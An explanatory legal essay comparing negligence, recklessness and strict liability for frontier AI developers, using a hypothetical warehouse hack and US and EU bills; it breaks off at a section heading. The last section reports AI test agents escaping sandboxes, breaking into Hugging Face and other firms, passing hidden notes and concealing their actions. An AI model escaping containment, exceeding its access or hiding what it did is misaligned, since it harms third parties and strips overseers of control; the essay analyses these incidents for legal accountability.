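# Whether liability should cover negligence as well as deliberate misconduct by AI developers

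## What the fault standards mean and who can be held to them

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. Lawmakers and legal scholars disagree about how much fault should trigger that duty when the harm comes from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify these companies by computing power, cost or revenue. Under a deliberate-misconduct rule, the developer is liable only for harm it intended or harm from an unjustified risk it knowingly took. A negligence rule also makes it liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, whether or not anyone at the company noticed the danger.

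Negligence is already the default standard in US tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see no exception for AI developers. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A legislature that limited liability to deliberate misconduct would therefore take away a claim that injured people now have.

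Suppose a lab wants to test how well its new AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, can hack. The staff run the test in an environment they believe has no connection to the internet, but one server, which the lab uses to download software, is still connected. Through it, the agent breaks into the systems of a company that runs refrigerated warehouses and takes over the machines that control the cooling. By morning the company's food has spoiled and several shops have nothing to sell. Nobody at the lab had heard of the company or wished it any harm, much as in the real break-ins of 2026. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a similar hypothetical, in which a computer worm escapes from a model test and damages machines around the world. They think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law if it had been careless.

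### From intent to strict liability

Much of the vocabulary comes from criminal law, especially the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American courts and legislatures have drawn on. Federal criminal law has no uniform definitions of these terms. To explain the Code's terms, the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) uses the example of a glass that falls from a rooftop restaurant onto someone below. A patron may have thrown it at a rival fan, dropped it into a crowd, or left it on the ledge with or without noticing the danger. Similarly, the food spoils in every version of the lab's case, and only what the staff knew and did changes.

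Suppose the staff want to see the agent attack a live target, so they leave the connection open and direct the agent to shut down the warehouse's cooling. They act purposely, because they aim to cause the harm. Now suppose they have no interest in the warehouse but want the data from another run. They have watched the agent use the open connection in each of its last ten runs and wreck whatever it reached, and they start an eleventh. They act knowingly, because they are aware that harm is practically certain. Tort lawyers generally call both states of mind "intent". In a 2021 Supreme Court opinion quoted in the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan explained that they rank above the rest because both involve "a deliberate choice with full awareness of consequent harm."

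Under the Code, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes the opposite. An engineer who thinks the link is very probably open therefore knows for legal purposes that it is open, even if he avoids checking. This does not mean he knows that anyone will be harmed, because that requires practical certainty.

Recklessness is a lower standard. Suppose an engineer writes to the head of the test that the link may be open and that the agent tried to get out last month. The head reads the message, reckons that a fix would take two days, and starts the run, hoping that nothing will happen. In the Code's terms, she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and she is reckless if doing so was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Her conduct is deliberate because she disregarded a risk she was aware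 of. Choosing to run the test would not be enough, since almost every lab accident begins with something somebody chose to do.

Proposals to hold AI developers liable only for deliberate wrongdoing normally include recklessness. Without it, they would achieve little, because hardly any developer wants its agent to wreck a warehouse. If the rule covered only intentional harm, the head of the test would escape liability even though she had the warning open on her screen.

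A head of test who never opened the message is a harder case. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* (2025), a model jury instruction for elder-abuse cases, a defendant is reckless only if he knew that harm was highly probable. The Massachusetts model instruction, *Recklessness* (2022), also covers a defendant who had reason to know the facts that created the risk, so an obvious danger can be enough. A jury might therefore find the lab reckless for the unread warning under the Massachusetts wording, but merely negligent under the Californian one. Rapp argues more generally in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that judges have failed for two hundred years to define the concept clearly. A statute that limited liability to "reckless" conduct without defining the word could cover much of the carelessness its drafters meant to exclude.

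Gross negligence does not require awareness of the risk. In this version of the example, the staff sincerely believe that the environment is sealed, but nobody has ever tested it, although other labs test theirs before every run. The agent also works overnight with no one watching. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025) reserves the term for someone who took no care at all or fell extremely far short of the care a reasonable person would have taken. An extreme departure from an industry standard can qualify, but simply failing to guard against a dangerous condition typically does not, at least in the Californian cases on signed waivers. The instruction's notes quote a 1941 treatise by the torts scholar William Prosser, who reported that many courts found the term so empty of meaning that they read it as requiring recklessness or wilful misconduct,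 while most took it to differ from ordinary negligence only in degree.

Ordinary negligence doesn't require conduct that extreme. This time the lab did check the seal, using a script that tested every server on a list, but the engineer who wrote the list left one off and no colleague reviewed it. The engineer made an everyday mistake in good faith, but the lab was still negligent if a reasonably careful lab would have had a second person check the list. The Massachusetts instruction lists "inadvertence, incompetence, or carelessness" as the usual sources of negligence, all of which are compatible with good intentions.

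Under the Code, proof of a worse state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so a negligence rule covers everyone whom a deliberate-misconduct rule covers. It also covers labs that never checked or checked badly, which a deliberate-misconduct rule does not.

Strict liability would go further than either. Suppose two outside firms had tested the environment, staff watched the run throughout, and the agent escaped through a software flaw that nobody had yet discovered. A negligence claim would fail because the lab took every reasonable precaution, but under strict liability the lab would still pay. American courts apply such a rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably join the list, though they note that courts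 are reluctant to lengthen it. The other route is product liability, some forms of which are strict. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims go forward against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a ruling that Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls a game-changer. Product liability would probably do little for the warehouse company, because, as Ramakrishnan observes, it does not cover harm from a model that its developer is using internally and has not sold or distributed.

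### The four elements of a negligence claim

Carelessness alone does not win a lawsuit. The claimant has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. (The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) leaves three questions to the jury: whether the defendant was negligent, whether the claimant suffered harm, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.)

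The warehouse company can easily show that the developer owed it a duty, because spoiled food is damage to property, and a developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The shops have a weaker claim because they lost only sales, and negligence law protects people against purely economic loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious gap for AI, because existing doctrine may leave nobody liable if a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, or if a chatbot draws a child into sexualised conversations that cause severe distress. He proposes that courts widen the developer's duty to cover agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person had done them.

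To decide whether a lab breached its duty of care, a court compares the lab's precautions with those a reasonable lab would take, and it expects more care when the danger is greater. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, violating a safety statute is strong and sometimes conclusive evidence of negligence, and ignoring industry standards also counts heavily. Complying with regulations is normally necessary to avoid a finding of negligence, but not sufficient. It is uncertain how courts will apply these rules to general-purpose models, because there was little if any case law on the companies that build them when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote. In October 2024, the American Law Institute approved a project to draw up principles of civil liability for AI from existing tort doctrine.

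The warehouse company must also prove causation, which depends partly on whether a second reader would have spotted the missing server. If the agent had another way out that no reasonable check would have found, the missing review may have made no difference. The injury must also have been foreseeable. Courts apply this test somewhat flexibly, but a lab that was measuring an agent's ability to hack would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen hacking. Finally, the company must have suffered damage. If the agent had got out and looked around without doing any harm, the company would have no negligence claim, however careless the lab had been.

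### Compensation, punitive damages, fines and crimes

People who argue about "liability" for negligence may have different sanctions in mind, and American law requires different degrees of fault for them. Ordinary negligence is usually enough for compensation, which covers the victim's loss, and the claimant has to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true.

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. California's *Civil Code section 3294* allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes "despicable conduct" in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a jury might consider punitive damages for the head of test who read the warning, but not for the engineer who left a server off a list. Some states set a lower bar. Massachusetts, for example, allows punitive damages for gross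 negligence when someone has died.

A regulatory fine punishes the breach of a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. If a regulation required labs to record every outside connection in a test environment, a regulator could fine the lab for the unrecorded server even if the agent had never found it. The statute determines whether the regulator must also prove fault, and many civil penalties require proof only of the breach.

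Criminal punishment generally requires more fault than other forms of liability. Where a statute is silent about state of mind, the Model Penal Code sets recklessness as the minimum. Negligence is enough only where the legislature has said so, and even then the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is closer to gross negligence than to ordinary negligence. Some crimes require more fault than this, and others less. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 253. Union of Act and Intent* provides for offences in which ordinary negligence is an element, and some regulatory crimes, typically those concerning things like explosives and toxic substances, require no guilty mind.

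Most punitive damages and most serious crimes already require something worse than ordinary carelessness, so the choice between the two rules mainly affects compensation. Someone can think the lab should pay for the spoiled food without thinking its engineer should go to prison.

### Who answers for the harm

An AI agent cannot be the defendant. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on English law starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. California bars defendants from pleading as a defence that the AI acted autonomously.

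The usual defendant is the company. Morris's *Introduction to Tort Law* warns employers that they can be liable for what their employees do, and a company is ordinarily liable for negligence its employees commit in the course of their work. The company can also be negligent itself, for instance if it has no procedure for checking test environments. The engineer who made the mistake remains personally liable in principle but seldom pays. Her savings would not cover a warehouse of food, so claimants pursue her employer, and many employers promise to bear such costs for their staff. An executive is generally liable only if the claimant shows that she took part in the careless conduct or directed it.

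A court can fairly easily attribute carelessness to a company by comparing what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done, but awareness is harder to attribute. Suppose the engineer who set up the download server knows about its outside connection, a researcher on another team knows that the agent searches for ways out, and the head of the test knows neither fact. Together the two facts reveal an obvious danger, but nobody knows both, so nobody has consciously disregarded it. That may be a complete defence under a deliberate-misconduct rule, but it is hardly a defence under a negligence rule, because a reasonable lab would have made its staff share what they knew.

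The seniority of the person who knew can also matter. For punitive damages against a company, California requires that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the misconduct, or knew beforehand that the employee was unfit and kept him on in conscious disregard of others' safety. If a junior engineer had read the warning and told no one, the lab could owe the warehouse company compensation for the engineer's negligence but no punitive damages. If a legislature added the same requirement to a deliberate-misconduct rule, compensation itself would depend on what a few senior people had known.

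## Where current laws and bills draw the line

According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), no US federal statute deals specifically with liability for AI agents, so claimants rely on existing law, including negligence. Stone's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a suit against xAI by a woman who alleges that its chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She claims negligence and three kinds of strict product liability. Since 2024, lawmakers have proposed statutes that would codify the negligence rule, extend it or limit it.

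### California's duty of reasonable care

The best-known attempt to write a negligence standard into a statute for frontier developers was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and costing more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, and to take reasonable care that their models did not pose unreasonable risks of "critical harm". Broadly, that meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which critics thought no developer could give. In August 2024 Wiener replaced it with reasonable care, a standard that courts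 already knew how to apply.

The bill listed what a court should consider in deciding whether a developer had been careful enough, including how good its safety protocol was, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The state's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

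OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly to the bill's selection of models by size and cost, not to its standard of care. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 creates no general duty of reasonable care, but it does not protect developers from negligence suits either.

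### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would reduce existing liability. Under its central clause, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not intentionally or recklessly cause, if it has published certain safety documents. The clause is not limited to damages or to any particular kind of claim.

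A developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. "Critical harm" means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, which the model caused or materially enabled. The harm must come either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person had done it. The definition resembles SB 1047's, but here it identifies harms for which developers would have less liability than they do now. If a human hacker directed a model step by step to shut down a power grid, the definition would not cover the harm, so ordinary negligence law would still apply to the developer.

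Ordinary law would also still apply to smaller accidents, so the bill would excuse carelessness only when the consequences were worst. The lab whose engineer left a server off the list, which let its agent escape and spoil a warehouse of food, would have to pay because the loss is far below $1 billion. If the same mistake let a released model into thousands of warehouses and $1 billion of food was destroyed, the lab would owe nothing as long as its documents were in order, because leaving a server off a list by accident is not reckless.

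To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol and must have followed it before releasing the model. The protocol must include a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing procedures, the thresholds at which it treats a model as posing a critical risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, its cybersecurity, and its plans for monitoring and reassessing the model. On release, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessment results and the steps it took in response. It may redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets. The bill sets no minimum standard for testing or mitigations, so a developer could keep its protection by following a protocol that required little of it. SB 1047 would have had courts weigh the quality of the protocol.

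The wording fits released models. A lab still testing an agent internally, like the one in the warehouse case, cannot have published a report "at the time of the frontier model's release", so it is unclear whether it could claim protection at all. The condition also requires adherence only up to the release, so a developer that later abandoned its promised monitoring would apparently still meet it.

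Developers would not need either document for a new model if they did not reasonably foresee a material difference, in capabilities or in risks of critical harm, from a model they had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or if it signed a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU code in 2025, so either might qualify. Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework would also count, and the act would lapse once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

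The bill does not define "recklessly" or specify who has to prove it, so judges would have to decide how much careless conduct the protection covers.

#### The argument over the bill

OpenAI backed the bill, saying that it reduces the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use the technology, as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). A spokesperson also cited OpenAI's work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for non-compliance, and hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. These are reasons to publish safety plans and keep rules uniform, but they don't explain why a developer that publishes a plan should be excused for carelessness. A legislature could require the plan and leave negligence law as it is, as California did with SB 53.

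Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its relations with US state and local governments, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." That overstates it, because reckless developers and those whose models did less than catastrophic damage would remain liable. But the description is fair for a careless developer facing a claim over a catastrophe.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not commonly require intent or recklessness, because the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter. She also expected intentional wrongdoing involving AI to be very hard to prove. Her comparison depends on treating frontier development like storing explosives, which no court has clearly done. But SB 3444 also requires more fault than ordinary negligence law does, so her objection does not depend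 on the comparison. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on stricter bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible". In his view, developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261. In Munis's summary, the bill would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and create a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. It would protect children more than negligence law usually does, because it covers purely emotional injury.

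Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) records its referral to a subcommittee on AI and social media, followed by two committee deadlines, the second on 24 April. It shows no vote through 27 March. In mid-April, both SB 3444 and SB 3261 were still before the legislature, and experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Bills that the current General Assembly does not pass lapse when its term ends in January 2027.

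### Federal bills on compensation

The most detailed federal text on compensation is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced in September 2025 as S.2937. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. A claimant could win in four ways:

- by proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system;
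- by proving that it failed to take reasonable care over instructions and warnings;
- by proving that the system did not match an express promise about it;
- by proving that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed.

The first two follow the negligence standard. The last is strict, so the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". In a design claim, the claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A product that breaks a safety regulation counts as defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. Complying with the regulation helps the developer but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

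The bill would also widen the kinds of harm that count, to include financial and reputational injury and emotional distress. The shops that lost sales after the warehouse break-in have a weak claim under existing negligence law, but they could argue that the bill covers their losses. Their claims and the warehouse company's might still fail because the lab never distributed the agent. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, but claims for defective design and for strict liability both depend on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and it is unclear how those words would apply to such a system.

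The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted supporters of the bill, including the strategy chief of the AI company Bria AI, who hoped for clear standards of responsible development rather than only punishment afterwards. Reason magazine's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that the bill would set American AI back. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) raised two narrower problems. The bill would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm came before it, which may be unfair to developers who could not have known the rule. Courts may also struggle to identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that keeps learning.

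In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes its provisions as close to those of the AI LEAD Act. They would allow negligence, strict-liability and warranty claims for property damage, physical injury, financial and reputational harm, and psychological anguish. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the firm wrote, and Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* still described it as a draft after early June.

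Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released a shorter proposal on 7 October 2026. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A third party is someone like the warehouse company, which never used the model or signed a contract with the lab. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also describes the proposal as draft legislation rather than an introduced bill.

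### Criminal liability for hacking by agents

The AI Agent Accountability Act would set different standards for companies that run agents and those that build them. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, announced it on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would extend the federal computer-crime statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

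"Had reason to know" covers a developer that never noticed the danger but should have. This part of the test might rarely matter for frontier developers, who already know their models' hacking ability because they measure it. The dispute would be over whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is the usual question in a negligence case. The lab with the unlisted server might lose on that point, and would then face criminal as well as civil liability for an everyday mistake. Criminal liability would be unusual here, since most serious crimes require more than ordinary negligence.

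Hawley has described his plan more narrowly. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that companies would be liable "when they design the agents in a reckless fashion". The bill is broader than that if its text follows MeriTalk's summary of the developer's duty. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison. At a congressional panel two weeks later, which Keith covered in *Panel* (2026), participants warned against attributing criminal intent to a developer simply because its agent had committed an unlawful act. That objection has some force against a bill that sets the same standard for compensation and for prison.

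Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that the senators had introduced the bill. In November, Dickinson Wright wrote only that they had announced it.

### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Under negligence law, courts decide after an accident whether the developer was careful, while some federal proposals would have regulators check beforehand. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. The standard resembles the one in negligence law, but a company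 could breach this duty without injuring anyone, and a regulator rather than a victim would enforce it. President Trump suggested that he would not sign such a bill.

Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal law in October. According to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. With a judge's approval, the government could block a model if there was an imminent danger that it would do over $1 billion of damage, or that over 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries. The draft would also override some state laws. It addresses disasters of about the same scale as SB 3444 does, but mainly by trying to stop the model's release.

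The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit systems that outperform humans across most intellectual tasks or that could take away human control, and would require government approval for advanced models. Company decision-makers who recklessly violated it could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill is one of the harshest before Congress even though the prison term requires recklessness, which shows that the fault standard alone is a poor guide to how strict a law is. An executive who recklessly broke the ban could be imprisoned even if the forbidden system had harmed nobody. One who broke it through an honest mistake would apparently escape prison, but the company could still face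 other sanctions, including loss of permission to operate.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The act would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, and would make developers liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent." Harm would count as catastrophic if it caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Most businesses that only use or distribute a frontier model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them. Victims could still sue for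 negligence.

The model act's thresholds of 100 deaths and $1 billion almost match those of SB 3444, although SB 3444 also counts serious injuries towards its 100. Suppose a released model, acting on its own, does something that would be a crime if a human did it, and 100 people die. Under existing law, the families must show that the developer was careless. Under SB 3444, they would also have to overcome its protection for developers that were not reckless, while under the model act they would not have to show fault. Both texts treat catastrophes as a special case, but SB 3444 narrows developers' liability for them and the model act expands it.

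A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead classify frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. This would put the models under each state's existing product-liability law rather than create a separate rule for disasters.

### The European Union

European law separates fines from compensation, and negligence can lead to both. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine providers of general-purpose AI models that "intentionally or negligently" infringe the act, withhold information or refuse access for an evaluation. The Commission has had this power since August 2026, and the maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU competition law also uses the phrase "intentionally or negligently". A provider can be fined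 for overlooking a duty, but the money does not go to anyone its model injured.

The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable whether or not it was careless, though it normally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive would therefore not help the warehouse company, which would have to rely on national law. In Germany, for example, section 823 of the Civil Code makes anyone who intentionally or negligently damages another's property liable to pay for the damage.

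The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such national claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect agreement. National negligence rules stayed in place without the proposed help with proof.

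### How common a deliberate-misconduct rule is

The table gives the standard and latest known status of each law or proposal. If a proposal has not been introduced or enacted, its entry describes what its sponsors or reporters have said it would do.

| Law or proposal | Fault standard | Who is liable | Harms that count | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Lack of reasonable care | Anyone who owes a duty of care | Mainly injury and property damage | Compensation | In force |
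| California SB 1047 | Lack of reasonable care, among other duties | Developers of the largest models | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, among others | Civil penalties | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Breach of publication and safety-framework duties | Large frontier developers | None required | Civil penalties up to $1 million | In force |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, if safety documents are in order | Frontier developers | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Protection from existing liability | In committee on 27 March 2026; no enactment known |
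| Illinois SB 3261 | Causing the harm, for the child-safety provision | AI developers | Death, injury or severe distress of a child | Liability to be sued | Pending in April 2026; no enactment known |
| AI LEAD Act | Lack of reasonable care; strict for defective products | Developers and some deployers | Injury, property, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Compensation, civil penalties | Introduced in 2025; not enacted |
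| Blackburn's draft | Negligence; strict liability | Developers and some deployers | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act | Compensation, among others | Draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Recklessness for operators; reason to know and lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking damage or loss | Criminal and civil liability | Announced in October 2026; reported as introduced |
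| CLAIM Act | Would ease suits by third parties | AI developers | Harm caused by agents | Compensation | Draft |
| Senate duty-of-care talks | Lack of reasonable precautions | AI developers | None required | Demands for evidence, government audits | Under discussion in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Recklessness for prison terms | Decision-makers and other individuals | None required | Up to 20 years in prison | Introduced; in committee |
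| Future of Life Institute's model act | None (strict) | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | Compensation, civil penalties | Model bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | Providers of general-purpose models | None required | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None (strict), with defences | Manufacturers and some others | Injury, consumer property and data | Compensation | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
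| EU AI Liability Directive | Fault, including negligence | AI providers and users | Harm covered by national law | Compensation | Withdrawn in 2025 |

SB 3444 is the only text in this comparison that would make deliberate misconduct the general condition for a developer's liability, and only for very large harms. The Sanders–Casar bill uses recklessness only as the threshold for prison, and the Hawley–Murphy bill uses it only as the threshold for operators. Neither provision would stop an injured person from suing a developer for negligence. Other bills limit liability by different means. The RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect developers from some claims over errors by professionals who use their tools, and California's SB 813 proposed legal protection in return for private safety certification.

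The comparison shows only that an AI developer that wants protection from negligence claims is asking for an exception, both from existing law and from most of what legislators have proposed. It doesn't reliably measure legislators' views, because many of the federal proposals followed the hacking incidents of 2026, when few politicians wanted to be seen protecting AI companies, and several come from the same few sponsors. It also doesn't show that such protection would be wrong just because it is rare.

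Not all opponents of new liability favour that exception either. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) describes a Senate hearing in September at which Hawley demanded hard liability rules, whereas the White House and the industry preferred voluntary commitments. Voluntary commitments alone would leave the courts' negligence rule intact. That rule still stood in early December, when Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what could reach a final bill. The leading proposals it listed concerned safety standards, evaluations, incident reports and transparency rather than liability. Bills that the present Congress does not pass expire in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

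Most negligence law is state law, so federal lawmakers could still remove negligence claims indirectly by overriding it. They have not agreed whether to override state AI rules. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict and would let states set stronger protections. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Blackburn's draft expressly preserves generally applicable law such as the common law, which includes negligence. A federal statute without such a clause could lead to years of litigation over whether the warehouse company still had a claim.

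## Proving fault after an AI agent breaks into another company's systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. These cases resemble the warehouse example closely enough to show what a victim would have to prove under each fault standard, but no court has yet decided who is liable for any of them.

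### What happened, and what the developers knew

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, computing environments that it meant to seal off from the internet and from its other systems. It also switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products so the results would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents could still reach an internal server that supplied them with software, and on 8 July they got onto the internet through it. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and used them to get into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July to look for answers to the test.

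The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used somebody's account at another, unnamed service to store files and credentials. On 19 July agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

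OpenAI had received several warnings before 8 July. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on the software server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, closed the routes they knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day.

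OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." It also says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledges that training had reinforced similar cheating, which may have contributed to the incident.

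Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently studied the agents' behaviour and found that about 700 agents hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Outsiders still depend largely on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June, which matter most to a negligence claim.

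Anthropic's break-ins had a simpler cause than OpenAI's, a misconfiguration that left some of its test environments connected to the internet although Anthropic had told the models they had no access. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own hacking tests and found that several Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

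### Why hacking law may not reach the lab

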